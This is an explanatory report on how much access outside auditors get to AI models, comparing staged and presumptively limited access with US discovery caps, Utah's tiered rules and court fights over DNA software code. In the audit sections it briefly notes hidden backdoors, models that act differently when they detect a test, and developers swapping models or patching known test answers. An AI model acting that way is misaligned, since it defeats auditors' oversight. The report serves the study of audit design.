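# Staged and presumptively limited access for third-party auditors of AI models

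## What auditors ask to see, and what a presumptive limit is

A third-party auditor of AI is a person or body outside the company that built a model who checks the model, or the company's claims and practices, and reports on them. The company, or developer, holds the training data, its records and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. An auditor can do little without some of this material, and developers are reluctant to hand it over. A presumptive limit is one way to settle how much the auditor gets. It is a default cap on queries, inspections or document requests that the auditor can have raised by showing why the default is not enough. Staged access is a related approach in which the auditor receives more access in steps, each depending on what the earlier ones showed or left unresolved.

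### Auditors, internal teams and regulators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable models, divides the auditor's work into two parts. The auditor verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the developer's own safety policy. This can involve testing a model, reading incident reports and interviewing staff.

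Developers' own employees do much of the same work, usually with far better access, but their audits lack credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent. According to Brundage and colleagues, this is because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it, and its managers can press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. The AI accountability researcher Deb Raji adds in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that companies rarely publish their internal audits.

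A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand material and to punish. Auditors normally have neither power. They get access through a contract, or through a law that someone else enforces, and they produce a report. Raji's proposal would narrow that gap by having the US Federal Trade Commission share its existing statutory access with certified auditors.

Writers disagree about who counts as a third party. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term only for auditors the company has not hired, such as journalists and regulatory agencies. Brundage and colleagues also include firms that the developer pays. The broader definition is more useful for the most capable models, because developers who grant non-public access typically do so through individually negotiated contracts.

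### Four kinds of access

The usual vocabulary for access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adopts three of its terms and adds a fourth.

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs, as any chatbot user does. This is enough to answer some questions. If an employer screens applicants with a model that scores CVs, an auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says that inputs and outputs may be enough to establish unlawful discrimination in outcomes, but that assessing the dangers of malicious use may require much more access.

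Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. These help auditors estimate how likely a rare behavior is. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a one in ten chance of seeing it. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce that text without waiting for it to appear, though only for wordings the auditor thinks to check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main advantage of grey-box access over repeated sampling.

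White-box access is full access to a model's weights, architecture and activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. Using queries alone, the auditor can collect many conversations in which the answers do not change, but access to the activations also lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics internally and so cannot pander to them. A better classifier might still succeed, so the result is not proof, but it is a kind of evidence the auditor could not get from queries alone.

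Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs, internal tests, documents and staff. Cen and Alur give an example of when auditors need it. Around 2017, Facebook's post-ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider testing the feed might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but would have needed the ranking formula and the internal research to learn why they were there and what the company knew.

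Researchers draw the boundaries between these kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also class seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box. A contract for "grey-box access" is therefore unclear unless it lists what the auditor can do.

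### Too little, or the necessary minimum

Casper and colleagues wrote when outside audits of leading models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, limited to black-box access and a few documents. They argued that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures outside those guesses, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Finding no failures after a finite number of queries therefore doesn't guarantee that none exist. Auditors also can't tell from queries alone which part of a system produced a response. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and an auditor who can't separate the two doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers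 to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures systematically by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, to which they had full access, and then transferred them. They also worry that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can lead people to trust a system more than they should, and that black-box audits could become the norm just because they came first.

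Cen and Alur ask which material an auditor cannot do without. They consider the training data, the training procedure and the architecture without its weights, and find that none of these shows how the finished model behaves, because developers can use the same data, procedure or architecture to produce many models that may behave quite differently. An auditor therefore needs access to the finished model. Black-box access is the weakest form, comparable to being allowed to crash-test a car but not to take it apart, and so it exposes the fewest secrets. It also lets an auditor use one test on several developers' models, keep using it after a change of architecture, and try out situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that some audits need more, because queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it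 followed good practice.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur that queries can't answer everything, but they disagree about where an audit should start. Casper and colleagues think an audit that aims at serious scrutiny should begin with deep access. Cen and Alur start with queries and require a reason for each further item, which is close to the logic of a presumptive limit.

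Cen and Alur seem to overstate their case when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the developer serves the auditor the same model it serves everyone else, and if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. They list manipulation as an unsolved concern in their closing pages, and Cen has since returned to it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulate a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They also treat depth of access, number of queries and computing power as resources that can sometimes substitute for one another. If that is right, a developer unwilling to open a model's internals could sometimes offer a higher cap on queries instead.

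### Why developers hold back

Developers object to giving auditors access mostly because of trade secrets, privacy and copying. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable secret behind a commercial model. Even modest access can reveal other secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can infer details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. On privacy, NTIA gives the example that testing a loan model for discrimination might require applicants' personal data. A rival can also copy an expensive model without seeing its internals by training a cheaper one on its answers, a practice called distillation. White-box access adds the risk that someone will steal or reconstruct the weights.

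These worries have shaped recent negotiations. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period, could carry proprietary information to competitors. Secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the weights can reduce such risks. Casper and colleagues mention that developers may also want to limit access to avoid revealing poor performance or careless risk management, which could expose them to legal liability.

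Some of these reasons support a cap better than others. A limit on queries addresses distillation, which generally takes a large volume of answers, but it doesn't protect a secret that a single document would give away. The general test is proportionality, which weighs what the access would reveal against the burden and risk to the party that gives it. The result can differ for each kind of access within one audit.

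### Tiers, stages and presumptive limits

There are several ways to limit an auditor's access, and they are easy to confuse. A hypothetical audit helps distinguish them. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that tells patients whether to seek urgent care, and claims that the advice does not depend on whether the patient has insurance. Its audit agreement offers 20,000 queries, fifteen document requests, and five days of inspection at the developer's offices on a machine that displays the model's activations.

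The developer might sort auditors into tiers and give each tier different parts of this package. A university group might get only the queries, while an accredited firm with a confidentiality agreement gets everything. NTIA records a suggestion from GovAI, a research organisation, for a research interface with tiers based on trust. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) find that developers already use tiers, typically giving white-box access to internal teams, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors and black-box access to outside researchers. A tier can also depend on the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model with a sharp jump in abilities. In both cases, an auditor can stay in one tier for the whole audit, with no way to gain more access.

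Under staged access, a single auditor's access can expand over time. The accredited firm begins with queries alone. Its inspection days start in the third week, and only if the queries have not settled the question. It then requests documents if the inspection turns up something that can't be explained by examining the model alone.

The presumptive limit is the number attached to each allowance, together with the rule for changing it. Say the firm has used all 20,000 queries, including 800 in Spanish, half from patients who mentioned insurance and half from patients who said they had none. The chatbot wrongly failed to recommend urgent care 6 times in the first group and 12 times in the second. The second error rate is twice the first, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. With 4,000 queries in each group, the same error rates would be very unlikely to differ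 by chance. The firm therefore asks for 7,200 more queries. Its showing of need consists of the result so far, the calculation, and an explanation of why it cannot settle the question with its remaining allowances. The developer can grant the request, or a decision-maker named in the agreement can rule on it.

A presumptive limit can be changed if someone justifies the change, whereas a fixed cap cannot be changed and unlimited access on request requires no such justification. The limit also protects the auditor. The firm did not have to explain its first 20,000 queries to anyone, and the developer could not contest them one by one. But if the default is too low for ordinary work, auditors have to negotiate for more access in every audit.

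No AI law or published proposal appears to set numerical caps of this sort. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to state the conditions for expanding, restricting or revoking access, with quick independent mediation of disputes, but they give no figures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum rather than a cap. Charnock and colleagues report that it gives auditors at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. The closest existing example of a numerical cap that can be exceeded by showing need is in American civil litigation.

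### Asking for evidence that the auditor has not seen

The auditor could easily justify asking for more Spanish queries by pointing to the results it already had. Requests for documents are harder to justify. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company once wrote a memo warning that nearly all of the Spanish training conversations came from private clinics, whose patients had insurance. The memo would explain the whole pattern, but the auditor does not know it exists, so it cannot ask for the memo by name or say what it would prove. A request for everything about the training data would probably include the memo, but the developer could fairly object that the request is too broad.

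This is knowledge asymmetry, the developer's advantage in knowing what evidence exists, what it means and how to obtain it. It affects testing as well as paperwork. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early audit by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because most of the expertise in getting a model to perform near its limits is inside AI companies. METR was unlikely to ask for techniques it had not heard of. But Casper and colleagues also warn that an auditor who relies on the developer to suggest what to test gives up some independence.

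There are partial remedies. A developer can vouch for what it does not show. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement takes little effort and discloses almost nothing, but the auditor has to take it on trust. Brundage and colleagues publish a long list of records that a developer may hold, from computing logs to board minutes, so an auditor can at least learn what sorts of records to request. They also suggest drawing logs at random, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess which ones matter. Even so, they see the central difficulty of the most demanding audits as confirming that a developer has left out nothing important, which they call the completeness problem.

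Much then depends on what an auditor must conclude when evidence is missing. Cen and Alur examine this question for a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software but does not fix the period that an employer's data must cover. If the auditor presumes that the software complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the employer does best to hand over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the employer has a strong incentive to produce any evidence that it does. Brundage and colleagues would apply part of this second rule to access by having auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses a request without adequate justification. That would discourage the chatbot company from withholding the memo once the auditor had asked for it, but would not help if the auditor never thought to ask.

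## Numerical limits in American civil discovery

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over information before trial, even information that damages the side holding it, through a process called discovery. One party's lawyers send a request, the other party's lawyers answer or object, and a court usually steps in only if they cannot agree. Like an auditor, the requesting party knows less than the party holding the information, but unlike most auditors, it can turn to a court that can order the other side to comply and punish a refusal.

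### Default limits in the federal rules

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal courts, cap some kinds of request but not others. Rule 33 lets a party send each opposing party up to 25 interrogatories, which are written questions that must be answered under oath. Each separate subpart counts toward the cap, so lawyers can't get around it by packing several questions into one. However, the committee that drafted the rule advised counting a question about a type of conversation only once, even if it asks for the time, place, people present and content of each.

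Rule 30 covers depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in person under oath. Each side may take ten depositions, and a deposition may last up to seven hours on one day. The limit of ten applies to the whole side, so three plaintiffs suing together share ten depositions.

Rule 34 covers requests for documents, data and physical inspection, but has no numerical cap. A cap would do little to limit the work, since one request for all emails about a product can cover a million pages. The rule instead requires the requesting party to describe what it wants with reasonable particularity.

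The parties can raise the caps on questions and depositions by agreement, without asking a judge. If they disagree, the party that wants more has to ask the court. Both rules refer the judge to Rule 26, which governs all discovery, instead of creating a special test. Rule 30 requires the judge to allow extra depositions to the extent that Rule 26 supports them. Many judges also ask whether the first ten depositions were necessary, so that a party can't use up its allowance on minor witnesses and then ask for more.

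The main test is proportionality. Rule 26(b)(1), which EDRM's *Rule 26* reproduces as amended in 2015, allows discovery of material that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge considers six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- the parties' relative access to the relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
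- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The rule assigns no weights to these factors, and a small claim can still justify expensive discovery if the issue matters enough. A judge must also refuse requests that are unreasonably repetitive, or that seek information the requesting party could get more cheaply elsewhere or has already had ample opportunity to obtain.

Since 2015 the federal rules have expressly let a judge require parties to ask for a conference with the court before filing a discovery motion. The notes in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* report that many judges who hold such conferences find that these resolve most discovery disputes without the delay of a formal motion.

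### Data that is hard to reach

Some relevant electronic information, such as old email on backup tapes, is expensive to retrieve. Rule 26(b)(2)(B), added in 2006, sets out a procedure for such information that shifts the burden of proof from one side to the other.

The party holding the data first identifies the sources it considers not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost. It doesn't have to search them, but the drafting committee's notes say it should name them by category, so that the requesting party learns they exist. If the requesting party challenges this in court, the holder must prove the burden or cost. If the holder fails, ordinary discovery applies. Even if the holder succeeds, the requesting party can still get the data by showing good cause. To assess good cause, the committee's notes suggest looking at how specific the request is, what is available from easier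 sources, and how likely the search is to find something important. The judge can attach conditions, such as limiting the search to certain dates or making the requesting party pay part of the cost.

It is hard to show that a search would find something important before anyone has looked. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a New York case that influenced the 2006 rule, the court dealt with this problem by using a sample. Laura Zubulake, a senior saleswoman at the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS produced about 100 pages of email, but Zubulake had kept about 450 pages, so she knew that UBS had left some out. The missing emails were probably on backup tapes, which UBS argued would cost too much to restore.

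In May 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin ordered UBS to restore five tapes that Zubulake chose, at UBS's expense. This cost about $19,000 and produced some 600 relevant emails. Zubulake submitted 68 of them to the court as the most important. None was direct evidence of discrimination, but the judge thought they showed that the tapes held useful material not available elsewhere. Using the costs from the sample, UBS estimated that the remaining 77 tapes would cost about $166,000 to restore and search, plus $108,000 for lawyers to review the results. Scheindlin ordered the full search in July and made Zubulake pay a quarter of the restoration and search costs, with UBS paying everything else.

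Because Zubulake picked the five tapes, they may have held more relevant emails per tape than the other 77. Even so, the sample gave the judge a measured cost and actual emails to read, instead of only UBS's estimate and Zubulake's suspicion. It also helped reveal that UBS employees had deleted relevant emails after the company's lawyers told them to keep them. Scheindlin later allowed the jury to infer that the missing emails would have hurt UBS, and in 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

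### Why the caps came in, and why they did not get tighter

The caps on written questions (interrogatories) and depositions date from 1993, when more than half of the federal district courts already limited interrogatories through local rules. The drafting committee worried that growing volumes of information had made discovery more expensive and easier to misuse against an opponent. According to its notes, the caps were meant to have a judge review a party's plans before the party used these tools excessively. The committee did not want to prevent discovery that a case needed. The seven-hour limit on depositions followed in 2000.

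The committee also expected that parties would need to ask fewer questions, because they would have to give each other some basic information without being asked. The published draft, U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991), therefore combined changes to depositions with a new duty to disclose that information.

The 2015 amendments kept the numerical limits but changed the general test for discovery. Since 1983, the rules had let judges cut back disproportionate discovery. The amendments made proportionality part of the definition of what a party may ask for. They also removed a phrase about information "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence, which many lawyers had read as permission to ask for almost anything. The parties' relative access to information became a new factor in judging proportionality. The committee explained that when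 one party, often an individual, has very little information and the other has a great deal, the better-informed party will properly bear more of the burden of discovery. It added that the requesting party does not have to prove every factor by itself.

The committee had proposed going further in August 2013, by cutting the default limits from ten depositions per side to five, from seven hours per deposition to six, and from 25 interrogatories to 15. It also proposed the first limit on requests for admission, which are statements that the other party must admit or deny, and set it at 25. It had considered the same limit for document requests but dropped the idea before publication. The proposal drew more than 2,000 comments. Many lawyers, particularly those who represent employees and consumers, objected that five depositions were too few for ordinary cases and that judges would come to treat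 the new defaults as strict limits. The committee replied that it had never meant to limit necessary discovery, but it withdrew all of the proposed limits in 2014.

The objection applies to any presumptive limit, because the limit affects what a judge regards as normal, and a party that asks for twice as much starts at a disadvantage.

### Utah's limits by size of case

Utah had already adopted tighter caps. According to *Utah Law Developments*, the main part of the 2013 federal package was a proportionality requirement similar to one that Utah had introduced in 2011. Utah's rules had previously followed the federal ones, but the committee that revised them concluded that the federal rules suited large, complex cases, while most cases in Utah's courts were small. It also concluded that many people could no longer afford to sue.

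Utah's Rule 26 sets its caps by the amount of money at stake and, unlike the federal rules, also caps document requests. The current version in Utah Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure*, effective since May 2025, gives each side the following allowances.

| Tier | Damages claimed | Written questions | Document requests | Requests for admission | Hours of depositions | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
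| 1 | $50,000 or less | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| 2 | Over $50,000 and under $300,000, or no money claimed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 180 |
| 3 | $300,000 or more | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 210 |
| 4 | Family cases | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 90 |

The deposition hours are a total for all fact witnesses, and expert witnesses have separate limits. Even the top tier is well below the federal allowance, which comes to 70 hours for each side.

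A party that needs more than its standard allowance can seek what Utah calls extraordinary discovery, but only after using up that allowance and before the standard discovery period ends. If the other side agrees, the parties file a statement that the extra discovery is necessary and proportional, and each lawyer confirms having consulted the client about it. If the other side objects, the requesting party must persuade a judge. Utah always places the burden of showing relevance and proportionality on the party requesting discovery, which is stricter than the federal position.

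Utah Courts' *Disclosure and Discovery*, a guide for the public, describes how a dispute reaches the judge. The parties must first talk in person or by phone. The requesting party then files a statement of no more than four pages, with a draft of the order it wants. The other side has seven days to file an objection, under the same page limit, and its own draft order. The judge can decide from these papers, hold a hearing by telephone, or ask for more filings.

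A party that skips this procedure risks gaining nothing from its extra requests. In *Lewis v. Nelson*, a Tier 1 case, Lewis sent more requests for admission than the rule allows, and Nelson left most of them unanswered. Courts normally treat unanswered requests as admitted, as the trial judge did here. The Utah Court of Appeals (2015) disagreed because Lewis had not obtained an agreement or a court's permission to exceed the cap.

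Utah made low caps workable by expanding what each side must disclose without a request. Early in the case, each party has to provide the documents it may use to present its case and a summary of what its witnesses will say. A party usually can't use evidence at trial that it failed to disclose. The drafters expected this to let parties use their capped requests to find evidence that the other side would rather not produce.

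The penalty works well for helpful documents, which a party wants to use, but does nothing about harmful ones, which a party would rather keep out of court. In the chatbot example, it would encourage the developer to hand over favourable test results but not the engineer's memo. To get documents like the memo, the requesting party depends on its five, ten or twenty requests.

### What changed after Utah introduced the tiers

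The National Center for State Courts (2015), a research organisation, studied the effects of the 2011 rules by comparing about 52,600 cases filed in the first half of 2011, before the change, with about 47,500 filed in the first half of 2012. It followed both groups until mid-2014. Most of the analysis covered only cases in which the defendant had filed an answer (9,474 earlier cases and 7,555 later ones), since discovery rarely happens otherwise.

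Court records show little of what lawyers exchange in private, so the center also surveyed lawyers about particular cases and received 817 responses, an average response rate of 19%. It also spoke with 15 judges and, in a separate survey, asked lawyers to estimate the costs of typical cases.

The center had expected many requests for extraordinary discovery but found only 130. The parties agreed on 99 of these and disagreed on 31. Judges issued 64 orders in response and refused the request in only four. This approval rate is weaker evidence of how judges treat contested requests than it seems, because the parties had agreed on most of the requests. In the lawyers' survey, however, judges had granted six of the seven contested requests that respondents reported.

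The overall number combines tiers with very different request rates. Parties filed 43 requests in 220 Tier 3 cases, about one for every five cases, compared with 23 requests in nearly 4,500 Tier 1 cases. The default was apparently enough in most small disputes, but much less often in large ones. An audit of a leading AI model would probably be more like a Tier 3 case.

Cases also ended sooner in every tier. Settlements rose from 30% to 43% of Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, from 33% to 49% of Tier 2 cases outside family law, and from 38% to 56% of Tier 3 cases. The share of Tier 3 cases with a formal discovery dispute fell from 18% to 11%, though with so few cases the fall was only marginally significant. In debt collection cases, that share rose from 2.2% to 5.6%.

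It is hard to say how much of this the caps caused. Utah expanded automatic disclosure at the same time, and the center thought disclosure was the more likely reason for the extra settlements. Utah's courts were also introducing a faster procedure for discovery disputes and improving case management. Settlements rose even in cases where the defendant never answered and no discovery was likely. The center suggested that defendants were settling early because they knew the new rules applied, but a wider trend could have produced the same pattern. The center had no comparable cost figures from before 2011, so it could not test whether the rules had made lawsuits cheaper.

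Some parties got around the caps, most simply by claiming more money. Among personal injury and similar cases in which the defendant answered, the share in Tier 1 fell from 74% to 41%. The share of Tier 2 judgments below $50,000 rose from 31% to 48%, which suggests that some of those cases belonged in Tier 1. The judges also suspected lawyers of routinely agreeing to exceed the limits without telling the court, and some survey comments confirm that this happened. In 2023 a Utah rules committee considered proposals to abolish the tiers and to require court approval for all extraordinary discovery (Utah Courts, *Meeting Agenda*, 2023).

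Lawyers mostly kept to the numerical caps, with reported compliance generally above 90%, but they met the deadlines much less often. Among the surveyed cases that completed discovery, 38% in Tier 1, 25% in Tier 2 and none in Tier 3 finished gathering facts on time.

### Whether caps favour the side that holds the evidence

A cap that applies equally to both sides does more harm to the side that starts with less information. An employee who sues over a dismissal may have a few emails, while the employer has the personnel files, the managers and everyone's messages. If each side gets ten document requests, the employer loses little, but the employee may miss the file that matters. The employee can ask for more but, like the chatbot auditor, will find it hard to justify a request for something they haven't seen. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen,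 Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the same "Catch-22" in lawsuits over AI models and training data.

Some lawyers surveyed in Utah made this complaint. One wrote that the limits on questions and document requests seriously hurt only plaintiffs. Plaintiffs' lawyers in Tier 1 cases were also less satisfied than defence lawyers with how well the other side had complied with automatic disclosure. Of the written comments, 74% were critical of the new rules, though lawyers with complaints were probably the most likely to comment.

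Other findings from the evaluation suggest that a cap can instead help the weaker side when the stronger side has been using discovery to exhaust it. Defence lawyers complained about the scope of permitted discovery more than plaintiffs' lawyers did, and plaintiffs' lawyers were more likely to say that the rules had made discovery quicker and cheaper. In about a third of the surveyed Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases, neither side made any formal request, so the caps can't have limited discovery in those cases unless they deterred people from asking at all. Judges said that large firms could no longer overwhelm small ones with requests. More plaintiffs had lawyers after the change, and members of the rules committee thought this was because lawyers would now take cases that had previously cost too much to pursue.

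This last benefit wouldn't apply to an audit, because the developer does not send the auditor hundreds of requests in return. The survey also measured lawyers' satisfaction with what they received, and a lawyer who never learns of a damaging document has no reason to complain about missing it. In Tier 3 cases, 49% of lawyers agreed that disclosure and standard discovery had given them enough information to assess the other side's claims, and 28% disagreed. The evaluation shows that most parties in Utah managed within the caps and that judges usually allowed more when asked, but it can't show how often the caps kept important evidence hidden.

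### How specific a showing has to be

A party can stay within every cap and still miss evidence if the other side searches its own documents badly. The party holding the documents normally decides how to search them, and courts are reluctant to let its opponent check the search. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a summer 2026 decision from the federal court for Northern California, shows how much the opponent must prove before a court will allow this.

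Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn proposed to search the files of 19 people using 25 sets of search terms, then use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to identify the relevant documents among the results. Human reviewers would check samples. The subscribers objected that the search terms would discard relevant documents before the tool could assess them, and asked the court to make LinkedIn run the tool on everything. They also wanted figures on the tool, including its error rate, the number of people checking its work, and its estimated elusion, which is the share of the documents it rejects that are relevant.

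Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that she treated the demand for figures as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side conducted its search. Courts disfavour this and require the requesting party to identify a "specific deficiency" in what it received. The subscribers pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444, and the judge held that a large number alone did not suggest that anything was missing. Running the tool on every file would also have been a heavy burden, since just two of the 19 people had about 800 gigabytes of files.

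The subscribers lost two further requests on similar grounds. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes their attempt to have LinkedIn search the files of one of its in-house lawyers. LinkedIn had not preserved the files of an executive who had worked on the relevant contracts and left in 2021, and the subscribers argued that the lawyer's files would fill the gap. The judge required a "particularized showing" of relevant information that only the lawyer had. The subscribers could not provide one, partly because LinkedIn was already searching the files of two of the executive's supervisors. The subscribers also asked for text messages, citing a screenshot of executives texting about an upcoming business review. The judge found that the texts probably duplicated the review documents, which LinkedIn had already handed over.

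The standard for checking a search is somewhat circular. An elusion estimate is one of the best ways to discover whether a search is missing documents, but the subscribers had to show that documents were missing before they could see it. The judge said their concern about the search terms might have been justified if they had shown that the terms were too narrow. She gave both sides 21 days to discuss specific changes, after which the subscribers could return to court. They could, for example, suggest adding a product's internal code name that none of the terms covered, but only if they knew the name. Zubulake could prove that UBS's production was incomplete because she had kept her own copies of the emails, and few outsiders have anything similar.

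*Schulte* is a limited authority. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order does not bind other judges. The order also depended on the parties' 2023 agreement, which required them to disclose that they were using software to filter documents but not how well the software worked. LinkedIn had complied with that agreement.

A week earlier, the parties to *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same court, had agreed to exchange nearly all the figures LinkedIn's opponents failed to get, along with the instructions they gave their AI tools. They also agreed that if either side used search terms before an AI review, the other could inspect a sample of the documents the terms had excluded. Minerva26 concludes that a party should negotiate for this information at the start of a case, when it still has something to bargain with.

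## Court disputes over access to AI models, data and source code

The subscribers in *Schulte* could read the documents that LinkedIn had handed over, but a person who disputes the result of a secret program often has only the result and must persuade a judge that the program might be wrong before examining it. American courts have faced this problem most often in criminal cases that rely on DNA software, and more recently in lawsuits against AI companies.

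### One DNA program and two rulings

The Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Cybergenetics publishes the method but keeps the source code, about 170,000 lines, as a trade secret.

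The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, concerned a 1977 murder. An ordinary DNA test had matched Martell Chubbs to a profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans share. The DNA analysis program TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer wanted its source code to learn how the same evidence could produce such different figures. The trial judge ordered disclosure, and when prosecutors refused, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

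The appeal court overturned the order. It required a "prima facie, particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to the defence, a test it took from civil disputes over trade secrets. A DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, had sworn that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis. The court found this too general, because Jamieson did not explain how he would use the code or what it might reveal. The court also counted it against Chubbs that he already had manuals, patent documents and articles about TrueAllele, and that his lawyer seemed to understand the method. Chubbs pleaded no contest the following year, according to Cybergenetics (2022).

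In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reached the opposite result from *Chubbs*. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. Before New Jersey's criminal courts admit a new scientific method, they hold a hearing on whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Pickett's lawyers wanted TrueAllele's code in time to cross-examine its developer, Mark Perlin, at that hearing.

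The court held that a defendant must show a "particularized need". It told judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; whether a protective order can keep the secret safe; and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this burden, and the court ordered disclosure of the code, along with bug reports, change logs and test records.

The two courts asked for much the same evidence, but only Pickett's lawyers were able to supply it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, submitted a 24-page declaration on how errors arise in such programs, which records a reviewer needs, and why he had to run the code as well as read it. He had already examined the code of two similar programs. One was FST, which New York City's medical examiner had developed and prosecutors had relied on in thousands of cases. After a federal judge made FST's code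 available, reviewers found that the program dropped some locations on the DNA from its calculation with no warning to the user, and so overestimated the likelihood of guilt. This behavior did not appear in the published descriptions of FST.

The best evidence for opening TrueAllele's code came from a different program, whose code outsiders could read only because another court had ordered it. Chubbs had no such example in 2014. The court's other example, a program called STRmix, is weaker. The opinion cites coding errors that affected 60 cases but concedes that testing had detected errors in STRmix before anyone outside read the code. STRmix (2021) responded that the supporting briefs contained some incorrect statements about its software.

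The judges also treated the developer's own research differently. The California court accepted peer-reviewed studies as evidence that TrueAllele worked. The New Jersey court noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the seventh, and that none of them had checked whether the code correctly carried out the method. It added that nobody can measure a true likelihood ratio. A laboratory can check a breathalyser's reading against a blood test, but it has no equivalent check for TrueAllele's answer.

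Cybergenetics lists results from a later comparison of several programs on Chubbs's data. They range from about 5 billion for a program called LRmix to 1.62 quintillion for TrueAllele. The spread suggests that the size of the number depends heavily on choices inside the program, which his lawyer had wanted to examine. It doesn't suggest that Chubbs was innocent, because all the results pointed to him.

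Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. The three exceptions were *Pickett*, a federal case, and a Virginia case in which Cybergenetics asked the judge to reconsider. All three are among the more recent cases, and in each the defence could point to errors that outside reviewers had found in comparable software. The legal standard for scientific evidence, which varies between states, made little difference to the outcome.

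The Appellate Division found that many of the 21 refusals had followed a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which itself relied on two studies that Perlin had helped write. The court called the result a "house of cards". The refusals therefore do not amount to 21 independent assessments of TrueAllele. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reports that within two weeks prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

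### Searching OpenAI's training data

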